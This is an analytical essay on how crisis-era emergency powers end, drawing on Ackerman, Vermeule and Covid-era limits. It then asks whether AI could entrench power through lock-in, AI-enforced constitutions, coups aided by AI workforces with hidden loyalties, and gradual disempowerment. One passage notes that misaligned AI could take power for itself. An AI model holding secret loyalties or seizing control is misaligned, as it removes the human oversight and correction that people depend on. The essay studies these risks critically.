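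Suppose 85% of legislators support an emergency at the first vote, and support falls by five points every two months. Under Ackerman's rule the emergency ends after six months, when renewal requires 80% and only 70% are in favour. If renewal required only a simple majority, the emergency would last fourteen months, or indefinitely if support stopped falling at 55%.

Ackerman expects the rule to change behaviour well before the emergency ends. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers carefully. Legislators who supported the emergency at first can oppose it later without looking weak on terrorism. Opposition parties would also hold a majority on the oversight committees and see all the documents. An opposition-led inquiry would report within a year of the end of the emergency.

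A required percentage means little unless the law specifies whether it is a share of the votes cast or of all members. Israel's vote of 29 to 7 was 81% of the votes cast, enough for Ackerman's highest step, but only 24% of the Knesset's members. In June 2026 Sri Lanka's parliament extended an emergency by 135 votes to 7 (Hiru News, *Parliament extends public emergency by one month with 128 votes*, 2026). The 135 votes were 95% of those cast and exactly 60% of the 225 members.

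Under South Africa's constitution, simple majorities can prolong a state of emergency for an initial period. After that, each three-month extension needs the votes of 60% of all members of the National Assembly. Ackerman welcomes this as the first rule of its kind, but notes that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats and could have extended an emergency on its own.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's remedy defeats itself, because the frightened legislators and ambitious presidents he blames for excessive emergency laws would have to adopt the rising thresholds and then respect them. The objection is strongest for the United States, where Ackerman proposes an ordinary statute. A simple majority could repeal it with the president's signature in the week after the next attack.

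Officials could also bypass the thresholds by using other legal authorities, and a critical review of Ackerman's ideas in The New York Review of Books objected that nothing in the plan would stop them. Poland's constitution limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with a single extension of 60. In 2021 the government declared one along the border with Belarus for 30 days, then extended it by 60. When that ran out, parliament changed the ordinary border law to let the interior minister keep people away from the area.

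Egypt's constitution of 2014 also permits only one extension. From 2017 to 2021 President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi avoided this limit by letting each emergency lapse and declaring another soon afterwards. Ackerman foresaw this tactic, and under his plan the majority needed for a new emergency would fall only gradually after the old one ended.

Vermeule has also argued that if a constitution binds the government too tightly, a serious enough crisis will lead people to throw off the limits altogether. Legal History Blog's *Vermeule on the Publius Paradox* (2018) summarises this idea, which comes from the *Federalist* essays of the 1780s. Ackerman partly agrees. He criticises Poland's absolute limit for inviting lawlessness, and his own plan lets an 80% majority continue an emergency indefinitely.

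A country could still adopt such a rule despite Vermeule's objection, since the people who write it need not be the ones who panic later. South Africa's drafters had lived through the emergencies of the apartheid years, and many of the Indian politicians who tightened their constitution in 1978 had been imprisoned during India's emergency. Both groups also put the rule in a constitution, where a bare majority could not remove it. An American statute would not have drafters with that experience, and a bare majority could repeal it.

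### Courts, elections, inquiries and defeat

Ackerman describes a cycle in which judges tolerate emergency measures during a crisis and repudiate them afterwards. The US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu* (1944). Scholars attacked the ruling within a year, but the Court did not repudiate it until 2018. A cycle this slow can protect liberty only if serious crises are rare, and Ackerman thinks terrorism has made them too frequent.

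Judges can move faster when they ask whether an emergency still exists. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about a rent law that Congress had passed for Washington after the First World War, the Supreme Court held that a law justified by an emergency can become invalid when the emergency passes. It sent the case back for a lower court to examine the facts. Courts rarely go that far on national security, where they tend to defer to the executive.

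A change of government can end a measure more thoroughly. After the attacks of 11 September, British ministers revived the idea of identity cards, and a 2006 Act created a new national register. The coalition that took office in 2010, both of whose parties had opposed the scheme, abolished the cards within a year and destroyed the register's hard drives. When the government abolished wartime identity cards in 1952, it had left their register with the health service. Only about 15,000 people had the new cards, so no hospital or tax office had come to rely on them.

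Public inquiries seldom end a measure, because most begin after it is over, but they can lead to tighter limits on later ones. In October 1970 Canada used its War Measures Act against Quebec separatists, and police arrested about 500 people, most of whom never faced charges. An official inquiry later criticised the law, and in 1988 Parliament replaced it with an Emergencies Act that requires parliamentary approval and an inquiry after each use. The government first used the Act in February 2022, against protesters blocking central Ottawa, and ended the emergency after nine days. The inquiry found that the government had met the legal test for declaring an emergency, but in 2024 a federal judge disagreed.

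Defeat in war removes more than any of these methods. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, and a sunset clause set it to expire in April 1937. The Reichstag, which by then consisted of Nazi deputies and others who sat as the party's guests, renewed it in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943, and the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

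Even an occupying army may keep a measure it finds useful. The Allies abolished Japan's political police within weeks of occupying the country, but they kept the wartime Food Control Act of 1942 because they needed to feed the cities. The act gave the state control of the rice trade. Farmers came to depend on its guaranteed prices, and it lasted until 1995.

### Backlash after Covid

Some American governors now have less emergency power than they had before the pandemic. Michigan had two emergency laws in force at once. Under a 1976 law, an emergency ends after 28 days unless the legislature extends it, while under a 1945 law it continued until the governor ended it. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in the state, criticizes the 1945 law for letting the governor decide both when an emergency began and when it ended.

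In April 2020 Michigan's Republican legislature refused to extend the Covid emergency. Gretchen Whitmer, the Democratic governor, declared a new one the same day under a 1945 law that did not require the legislature's approval. The refusal had no practical effect until October, when the state Supreme Court ruled that law unconstitutional. Opponents had spent the summer collecting signatures to repeal it, and in July 2021 the legislature approved their petition, which Whitmer could not veto.

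In 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature voted to end the state's Covid emergency, but the state's highest court ruled that the resolution needed the governor's signature, much as *Chadha* had required at the federal level. Voters reversed this in May 2021 by amending the state constitution. An emergency there now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and a simple majority of both houses can end it sooner.

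Some of the conflict was within parties. In Ohio a Republican legislature overrode the veto of a Republican governor, Mike DeWine, to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had weakened public health powers by September 2021.

Higgs's ratchet predicts that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis, but Covid led to new limits on emergency powers. This may be because Covid restrictions, unlike most emergency powers, affected nearly everyone. The new limits are not obviously good, since some would also slow the response to a deadlier disease.

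### Which routes need an independent opponent

In Michigan, Pennsylvania and Ohio, the governor's opponents could change the law without the governor's consent. Most other ways of ending a measure also depend on someone the government does not control:

| Route | Who must be independent | Where that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal vote | Legislators able to defeat the government | Germany in 1937 and 1939 |
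| Rising majorities | A minority large enough to block | Hungary, which required two-thirds to declare some emergencies and whose ruling party held two-thirds of the seats |
| Court ruling | Judges whom the government cannot remove | Turkey in 2016, where the Constitutional Court declined to review emergency decrees after the arrest of two of its judges |
| Change of government | An opposition that can win elections | Egypt from 1981 until the uprising of 2011 |
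| Public inquiry | Investigators with full access whom the government did not choose | Partly in Canada, where the cabinet appointed the commissioner |
| Backlash | Voters or legislators who can bypass a veto | Pennsylvania, until the 2021 amendment |

A measure that is no longer needed can end even if nobody opposes it. The New Deal's relief agencies and most Covid tracing apps ended this way because their governments had little reason to keep them.

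Even a fixed limit that nobody can renew may depend on people with a reason to defend it. In a crisis, a consul of the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator, who served for at most six months and could not be reappointed. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three hundred years and reports that none broke the limit. But a consul could not appoint himself and held office for only a year, so he had good reason to guard his own power. In 82 BC Sulla became dictator with no time limit, after his army had taken Rome and both of that year's consuls were dead.

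## Whether AI would remove the usual causes of reversal

Death has often ended arrangements that nobody could end by law. Sulla gave up the dictatorship within about three years and died in 78 BC, and by 70 BC Rome's consuls had restored the powers he had taken from the people's tribunes. After Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. People inside government have undone measures by refusing orders or leaking secrets, as Edward Snowden did when he revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Rivals have also ended established arrangements. New firms undercut the merged companies of the 1890s, and Allied armies ended Hitler's Enabling Act. New technology can also upset an established order, as it did when foreign steelmakers overtook US Steel.

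Some researchers expect advanced AI to weaken all four of these causes at once. If they are right, the survival rates of past agencies and emergency powers are a poor guide to what would follow an AI transition, because those rates come from periods when rulers died and officials could refuse to cooperate. But a concentration of power is not in itself permanent disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available means of correction would fail.

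### Death, disobedience, rivals and invention

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. AGI is AI that can do practically all the mental work people can do. The philosopher William MacAskill extended their case in his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He thinks AGI would give people who want to control the future better means of doing so, and that fewer events would disrupt their plans.

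Rulers have so far had little control over what happens after they die. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to closely imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Medicine might also keep human rulers alive much longer. A ruler who did die could choose the preferences of AI successors, and perhaps of human children. A regime would not need to surveil citizens it had designed to support it. MacAskill also worries about democracies. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die. If moral progress works the same way, any society that designs its successors could stop its morals from changing.

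Rivals matter less if one country gets far enough ahead. If AI capability doubles every year, a country with a six-month lead has AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up its own development until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable. Even without a dominant power, defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could dislodge anyone else. Castles and trenches gave defenders that advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make it last.

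New inventions could stop upsetting the existing order if people and AI systems eventually discovered nearly everything there was to discover. In the meantime, better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that countries might use AI to make commitments they could not revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even when retaliating would hurt them.

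Most of this is prediction:

| Cause of past reversals | How AI might weaken it (argued) | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Rulers or their AI copies stay in office | Nothing of the kind |
| Officials refuse or leak | Automated police, soldiers and clerks obey | Governments have automated some surveillance and administration, but people still staff every army |
| Rivals compete | One power dominates, or defence always wins | Several countries and many companies compete in AI |
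| Technology upsets the order | Discovery eventually runs out | Technology, including AI, is still changing |

### A constitution that enforces itself

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. In MacAskill's summary, a government or company with unrivalled military strength would take four steps:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
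2. It builds its military and police AI so that these systems obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal systems, and consult the AGI when a case is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
4. It periodically reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems, which change as they learn, still have their original goals.

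Ordinary constitutions change partly because new judges read them differently. *Korematsu*, the 1944 ruling that upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, was repudiated in 2018 by a US Supreme Court with entirely different members. MacAskill compares consulting the reloaded AGI to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. If the court could always have consulted the 1944 majority in this way, it might never have repudiated the ruling.

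An AI-enforced constitution would also have an unusually strong default rule, because the AI would resist people who tried to repeal it. By contrast, the emergencies that Congress discovered in 1973 had continued only because no one had ended them, and they ended fairly easily once people acted.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, finds lock-in frightening by default but allows that locking in protections for human rights, for example, could be good. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, he asks how much of his argument would remain if lock-in were impossible.

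Two countries could use the same method to bind themselves to a treaty if each could inspect the other's military and police AI well enough to confirm its goals. Nobody can yet read an advanced model's goals that reliably, so both the treaty and the constitution depend on research that may not succeed.

The plan also depends on a dominant power that wants to keep the same arrangements. After 1945 the American authorities in Japan had as much control over another country's economy as any government is likely to get, yet within about three years they had largely given up on breaking up its big companies. MacAskill answers that lock-in can happen even if rulers are able to change their minds, as long as they don't, and a ruler without critics to answer may have little reason to.

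### Armies that cannot refuse

Today even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out. The commander of South Korea's army special forces testified that President Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of parliament during martial law in 2024. The commander did not carry out the order.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle once it is better than human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leader. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is good enough to help them seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of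 AI companies are the most likely plotters, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

Suppose a plot needs the help of 30 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or informing on the others. The chance that all 30 go along is about 21%. If AI does the work of 27 of them, the chance that the other three go along is about 86%.

No one has carried out a coup of this kind, but researchers have observed more modest uses of AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that help authoritarian government and found that different kinds of regime had similarly merged large databases, relied too much on automation, and left gaps in oversight. Many of the systems did not need accurate or advanced AI. A government can therefore weaken some checks on its power with existing tools, although it still needs people to act on their output.

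### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20 years, then use the 20 years to secure 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

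Emergency measures could keep leaders in power for the first ten years. MacAskill expects leaders to have strong reasons to protect their position during a fast AI transition, at least temporarily. Some of the tools for doing so, such as widespread surveillance, would also help against real dangers, including biological weapons that many people could make. Leaders could honestly present the surveillance as a temporary safety measure and still use it to stay in office.

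Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each period after that. The chance of never losing it is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \dots \approx 0.813$$

or about 81%. The result is quite different if the risk stays the same. In the table, the first period lasts ten years and each period is twice as long as the one before:

| Periods completed | Years so far | Survival if the risk is 10% a decade | If it is 10% a period | If it halves each period |
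|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | Almost none | 35% | 81% |
| Without end | Without end | 0% | 0% | 81% |

A regime with a constant 10% risk in each period becomes safer from year to year because its periods get longer, but it still falls eventually. A regime has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risk per period falls fast enough that the risks add up to a finite total. Risks that halve each period (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) meet this condition because they never add up to more than 20%, but risks of 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) do not, because their sum grows without limit.

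The 81% also depends on a low initial risk. Lewis's figures imply that a post-war American agency had about a 32% chance of ending within ten years. A regime that began with that risk and halved it each period would have about a 48% chance of lasting forever. A small risk that nobody can reduce matters even more in the long run. Even with the low initial risk, adding a 0.1% annual chance of a disaster that ends the regime would cut its chance of lasting 310 years from 82% to 60%, and its chance of lasting 10,230 years from 81% to almost nothing.

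Governments have used one period of control to secure the next, as Turkey's and Hungary's did when they changed their constitutions during emergencies. But these cases don't show that the risk of reversal keeps falling. The New Deal agencies' yearly chance of ending was lower after their first 12 years, but it then stayed near 1%. At that rate, the risk over successive periods of 10, 20 and 40 years rises from 10% to 18% and then 33%. For a regime's yearly risk to keep falling, AI would have to do what age and popularity did not do for those agencies.

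### The objection from constant change

Civilisation has changed throughout recorded history, and very few choices made thousands of years ago still have an identifiable effect. It is natural to expect that the effects of choices made during an AI transition will also fade.

MacAskill answers that past change does not guarantee future change. He compares society to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that instability can end, but friction stops the wheel, and it is less clear what would slow a society down. His case therefore rests on the claim that AI would remove the causes of change.

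MacAskill's historical examples support only part of his argument. To show that rulers regularly try to entrench their beliefs, he cites Mary I of England, who ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed it a few years later. The two queens show that rulers try, but also that a death can quickly undo the attempt. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, is a better example of success. It killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

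Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is more sceptical. In a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he granted that the US Constitution has shaped politics for more than two centuries and that Confucianism still influences China. But he thinks states have "some sort of half-life". Ancient Egypt was powerful for thousands of years but has little influence today. A half-life implies a constant hazard rate, under which the chance of survival tends to zero over time.

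Garfinkel conceded that if people eventually put their values into software and withdraw from running the economy and politics, the result could be much harder to change than a traditional institution. He was unsure how much this matters for decisions made now, especially if the handover takes a long time.

Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, he also questioned whether people could lose control of their future, since he doubts they ever had it. Nobody chose for farming to replace hunting and gathering, or for slavery and strict social hierarchies to spread afterwards. As long as societies compete or drift at random, no generation decides what comes next. He thinks technology and economics have driven long-run change more than shifts in values have.

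If Garfinkel is right that technology is the main cause of change, his view could support either side. AI might invent new technologies so quickly that no regime could keep up. But if discovery eventually runs out, the main cause of change would disappear. The dispute is then partly about whether the upheaval or the tools for controlling it would come first, which historical evidence cannot settle. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly conclude that the best-known disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and only secondarily about the technology itself.

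An evolutionary psychologist raised a different doubt in a forum post, *Could a permanent global totalitarian state ever be*. A species that reproduces biologically would keep evolving, and over tens of thousands of generations it might become better at resisting oppression. This is a reasonable objection to the word "permanent", but ten thousand human generations take about 250,000 years, and an arrangement that lasted for only ten generations would already have outlived nearly every modern institution built during a crisis.

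### Rivals, slow adoption and unreliable AI

Several governments and companies are developing advanced AI, and some, including Meta and DeepSeek, have published models that anyone can download. This competition makes a single dominant power less likely. It does less to protect citizens from their own government, because a country could enforce a permanent constitution within its borders without dominating anyone else. Foreign rivals would threaten such a regime only if they could attack it successfully or draw its people away.

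A state that fears falling behind its rivals also has a reason to give its AI systems more authority than it would otherwise choose.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society, and reject the view of it as something like a separate and possibly superintelligent species. As a review on Jotwell explains, their argument about timing separates three stages: a company invents a better language model, someone turns it into a legal research tool, and law firms gradually adopt the tool. The last stage can take much longer than the others because people and organisations have to change how they work. That would give voters, courts and rivals time to respond.

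In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. People have also taken up chatbots very quickly since the review called widespread adoption a distant goal. But using a chatbot is much easier than replacing an army or a civil service, so slow adoption is still a good reason to doubt that a government could soon do without its officials.

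Slow adoption of AI across the economy is a weaker reason to expect surveillance to stay limited. A secret agency that needs the help of only a few companies, as the NSA did for SHAMROCK, could adopt AI while most businesses were still deciding how to use it.

Narayanan also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments and companies and make society less resilient. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations could create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Although their forecasts differ, both camps see a danger in emergency safety measures that leave very few people or organisations in control of AI.

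In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise people who write about AGI for describing the institutions it will transform in a very stylised way. The criticism applies to MacAskill's dominant power, which behaves like one person with a settled plan. Real governments contain factions, which can turn on each other even without an outside threat. A defender of MacAskill's account could answer that AI is supposed to make rulers less dependent on factions, but a ruler would first have to get through the period in which factions still mattered.

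Unreliable AI would create trouble for a would-be dictator as well as everyone else. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it. Misaligned AI, whose goals differ from its users', could then take power for itself. Unreliability therefore makes a lasting human dictatorship less likely without making a return to the old order more likely. It also adds the kind of risk that a regime may be unable to reduce, which would lower the 81%.

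### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could lose their influence even if nobody plots against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need them. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have often had to offer schools or political rights in return. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

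Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that halves this part costs the government 40 billion, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI companies later pay 90 billion of the 100 billion, a strike that halves the rest costs only 5 billion, and the government can wait for it to end, even though people still have the right to strike and to vote.

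Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer and safer than before, with less crime and better public services, but AI systems write most of the laws and make most economic decisions. In the absolute case, people struggle to get food or housing because AI businesses can pay more for land and energy. The relative case is harder to notice, could begin during calm and prosperity, and might be difficult to reverse because influence in one area protects influence in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits.

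Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that crises contribute to this process. In this account, governments that keep responding to visible emergencies move money and experts away from long-term problems, hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, and eventually lose the expertise to take those decisions back. In Sahoo's simulation this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. The simulation uses no data from real institutions, so the figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

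The oil states offer some historical support for the basic mechanism, but nobody has observed the whole process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. People notice when a technology threatens them, and they organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks today's skilled professionals may be better placed to resist, and cites the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, partly for limits on AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI in different ways, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

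Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but it is less clear that they would succeed. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. In 1812 Parliament made it a capital offence, and the government sent thousands of troops to the textile districts. The screenwriters, by contrast, won restrictions on how studios could use AI, because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage.

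Jedlička also accepts that a government that crushes an uprising may strengthen the existing order, perhaps for decades. People therefore have a much better chance if they resist while employers and governments still depend on them than if they wait until the harm is obvious.

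## Which institutions of the AI transition would be hard to undo

In December 2026, governments and companies still need people to do most of their work, so people could still undo most of the arrangements built around AI. How hard an arrangement would be to undo depends on who has the power to end it, what happens if nobody acts, who owns the assets behind it, and who depends on it.

### Emergency and defence powers

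Presidents now use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, on the electricity supply that AI needs. On 20 April 2026 Trump issued determinations under the Act covering grid equipment, large energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas. The law firm Pillsbury explains that these let the Department of Energy offer grants, loans and purchase commitments. The determination on large energy projects includes data centres, according to Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026).

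The Defense Production Act has always had a sunset clause. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals, or about one every 17 months. It also lists two lapses in the past 40 years, in 1990–91 and autumn 2025, and Congress restored the Act both times. The clause did work once, in 1953, when Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven titles and dropped the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. When Congress wanted price controls again in 1970, it had to pass a new law.

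The latest extension of the Defense Production Act came in a stopgap funding package and runs through December 11 (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). A House committee has voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Under the bill, the president could put government orders ahead of a company's other customers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this might restrict the power. The effect might be small, though, because a national emergency about energy supply is already in force.

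More companies are likely to depend on the Defense Production Act as its funding grows. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since the 2020 financial year, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. The bill would also set up a subcommittee to assess how AI and semiconductors affect defence supply chains, according to the legislative news service Legis1. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) complains that a wartime law has become a general tool of economic intervention under presidents of both parties. In November 2026 Pentagon officials considered using the Act to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The Act gives the president no say over a private company's personnel,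 but one official thought it could be used to force Nvidia to shift production.

Companies will own most of what this money builds. The American government could sell its aluminium smelters to Alcoa's rivals after the Second World War because it owned them, but it cannot sell a private power station or data centre. It can still restrict how the owners operate. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an October order lets an electricity distributor move very large customers onto back-up power. Such orders burden a few rich companies that know exactly what they are losing and will probably press for the orders to end.

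### Orders to AI laboratories

The US government has already imposed one emergency measure on an AI company and withdrawn it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company cut off access for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). The order ended 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. It affected every customer at once, and one department could lift it.

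The legal power behind the June order remains. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies its most likely basis as the permanent export control law of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and broader public restrictions have often followed. The government did not publish the June order or its reasons, so other laboratories had little way of knowing what would lead to a similar letter.

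Trump's executive order of 2 June took a gentler approach. Ropes & Gray (2026) call it voluntary in form, though it gives the NSA a set of classified benchmarks and creates a period for government review before a model's release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* puts that period at up to 30 days and quotes a clause saying that the order authorises no mandatory licensing. The next president could revoke the order with a signature. But one part of the government's system for reviewing models, the federal centre that tests them under voluntary agreements with developers, has already survived a change of party. It began under Biden and continued under Trump with a new name (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

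The order also lets developers and the government choose "trusted partners" who get early access to models. Those partners will have a commercial reason to keep the scheme. Their competitors, who would gain from ending it, may not know which models are involved.

### Secrets that laboratories share with the government

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and have consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that officials and the companies had coordinated their public response after a week of conflicting warnings upset the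 markets.

The secrecy has a good reason, since publication would help attackers before anyone could fix the problem. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch to it faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency said the harms of delay include the exposure of sensitive information (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

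Most of the public reason for secrecy will disappear once the switch is complete, but the joint statement contains no end date, so the secrecy will continue by default. Intelligence agencies may also have stored encrypted messages that the weaknesses would let them read. Like SHAMROCK's old telegrams, these messages would give an agency a reason to keep the weaknesses secret long after secrecy had stopped protecting anybody.

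A mathematical secret is harder to keep than a telegram programme because outsiders can rediscover it. Two laboratories have already found weaknesses independently. If five other groups each had an independent 20% chance a year of doing the same, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67% within a year and 89% within two. A hostile government that succeeded would probably not disclose it, so the secret could become useless to defenders without becoming public.

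The habit of joint decisions about disclosure could outlast this particular secret. In a partial precedent, a panel of American academics recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. Some did, but the practice faded as more people outside government took up the subject. Far fewer organisations can build a leading AI model than can write a paper on cryptography, so today's arrangement has fewer members who might break it. A related law, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government, also expires on 11 December (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). If it lapses, companies could still share information but would face more legal risk.

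### Surveillance

France's algorithmic video system ends on 31 December 2030 if nobody acts. Towns and transport operators own many of the cameras, which they installed for other reasons and would keep. The expiry would therefore end only the analysis of the footage, which officials could restart by switching the software back on.

American immigration enforcement shows how an agency can come to depend on a supplier. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which combines records to help officers choose people to deport and track who leaves. The contract will end unless the agency renews it, and Congress could cut off the money sooner. But Palantir has supplied the agency's case-management software since 2014. To leave Palantir, the agency would have to move years of files and retrain its officers,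 and most of them would have a harder year than if they kept the existing system.

### Who controls the laboratories

The ownership rules of the main AI companies did not come out of an emergency, so they are not crisis-built institutions in the strict sense. But these rules would determine who runs the companies during an emergency and who profits from it afterwards.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. According to an October 2026 Fortune article, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not hold the company's stock directly, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this vote. The vote ends once the holding company has had fewer than three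 founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

The founders' control therefore ends slowly, as they leave. They lose it only when five of the seven have left. If each founder has an independent 5% chance of leaving in any year, that takes about 22 years on average. The chance that at least three remain after 20 years is 49%, compared with a 36% chance that the founder remains at a company that depends on one. Real departures are not independent, since a quarrel or a scandal could remove several founders at once.

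A non-profit foundation has the final say at OpenAI because it can appoint and remove the company's directors. It kept this right in the October 2025 restructuring, which left it with about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. The right has no end date, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments about it that they can go to court over. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it depended on people who wanted him to stay.

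Mark Zuckerberg holds roughly 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. When the company, then called Facebook, went public in 2012, it warned investors that control could pass to a successor of his choice if he died while controlling it. The Anthropic founders' control would gradually end as they died, but Meta's structure might last another generation.

### Computing power and models

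The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026. That share alone gives a Herfindahl index of at least 3,600, twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Computing power is also concentrated by country. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the capacity of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China.

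These positions erode faster than Alcoa's did. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 60% of it is less than a year old, and a company that owned 30% of the world's capacity and stopped buying for a year would be left with 12%. To keep its share, it has to keep earning enough to buy more chips. Increasing returns could help the leaders do this, because large profits from this year's models pay for the chips that train next year's.

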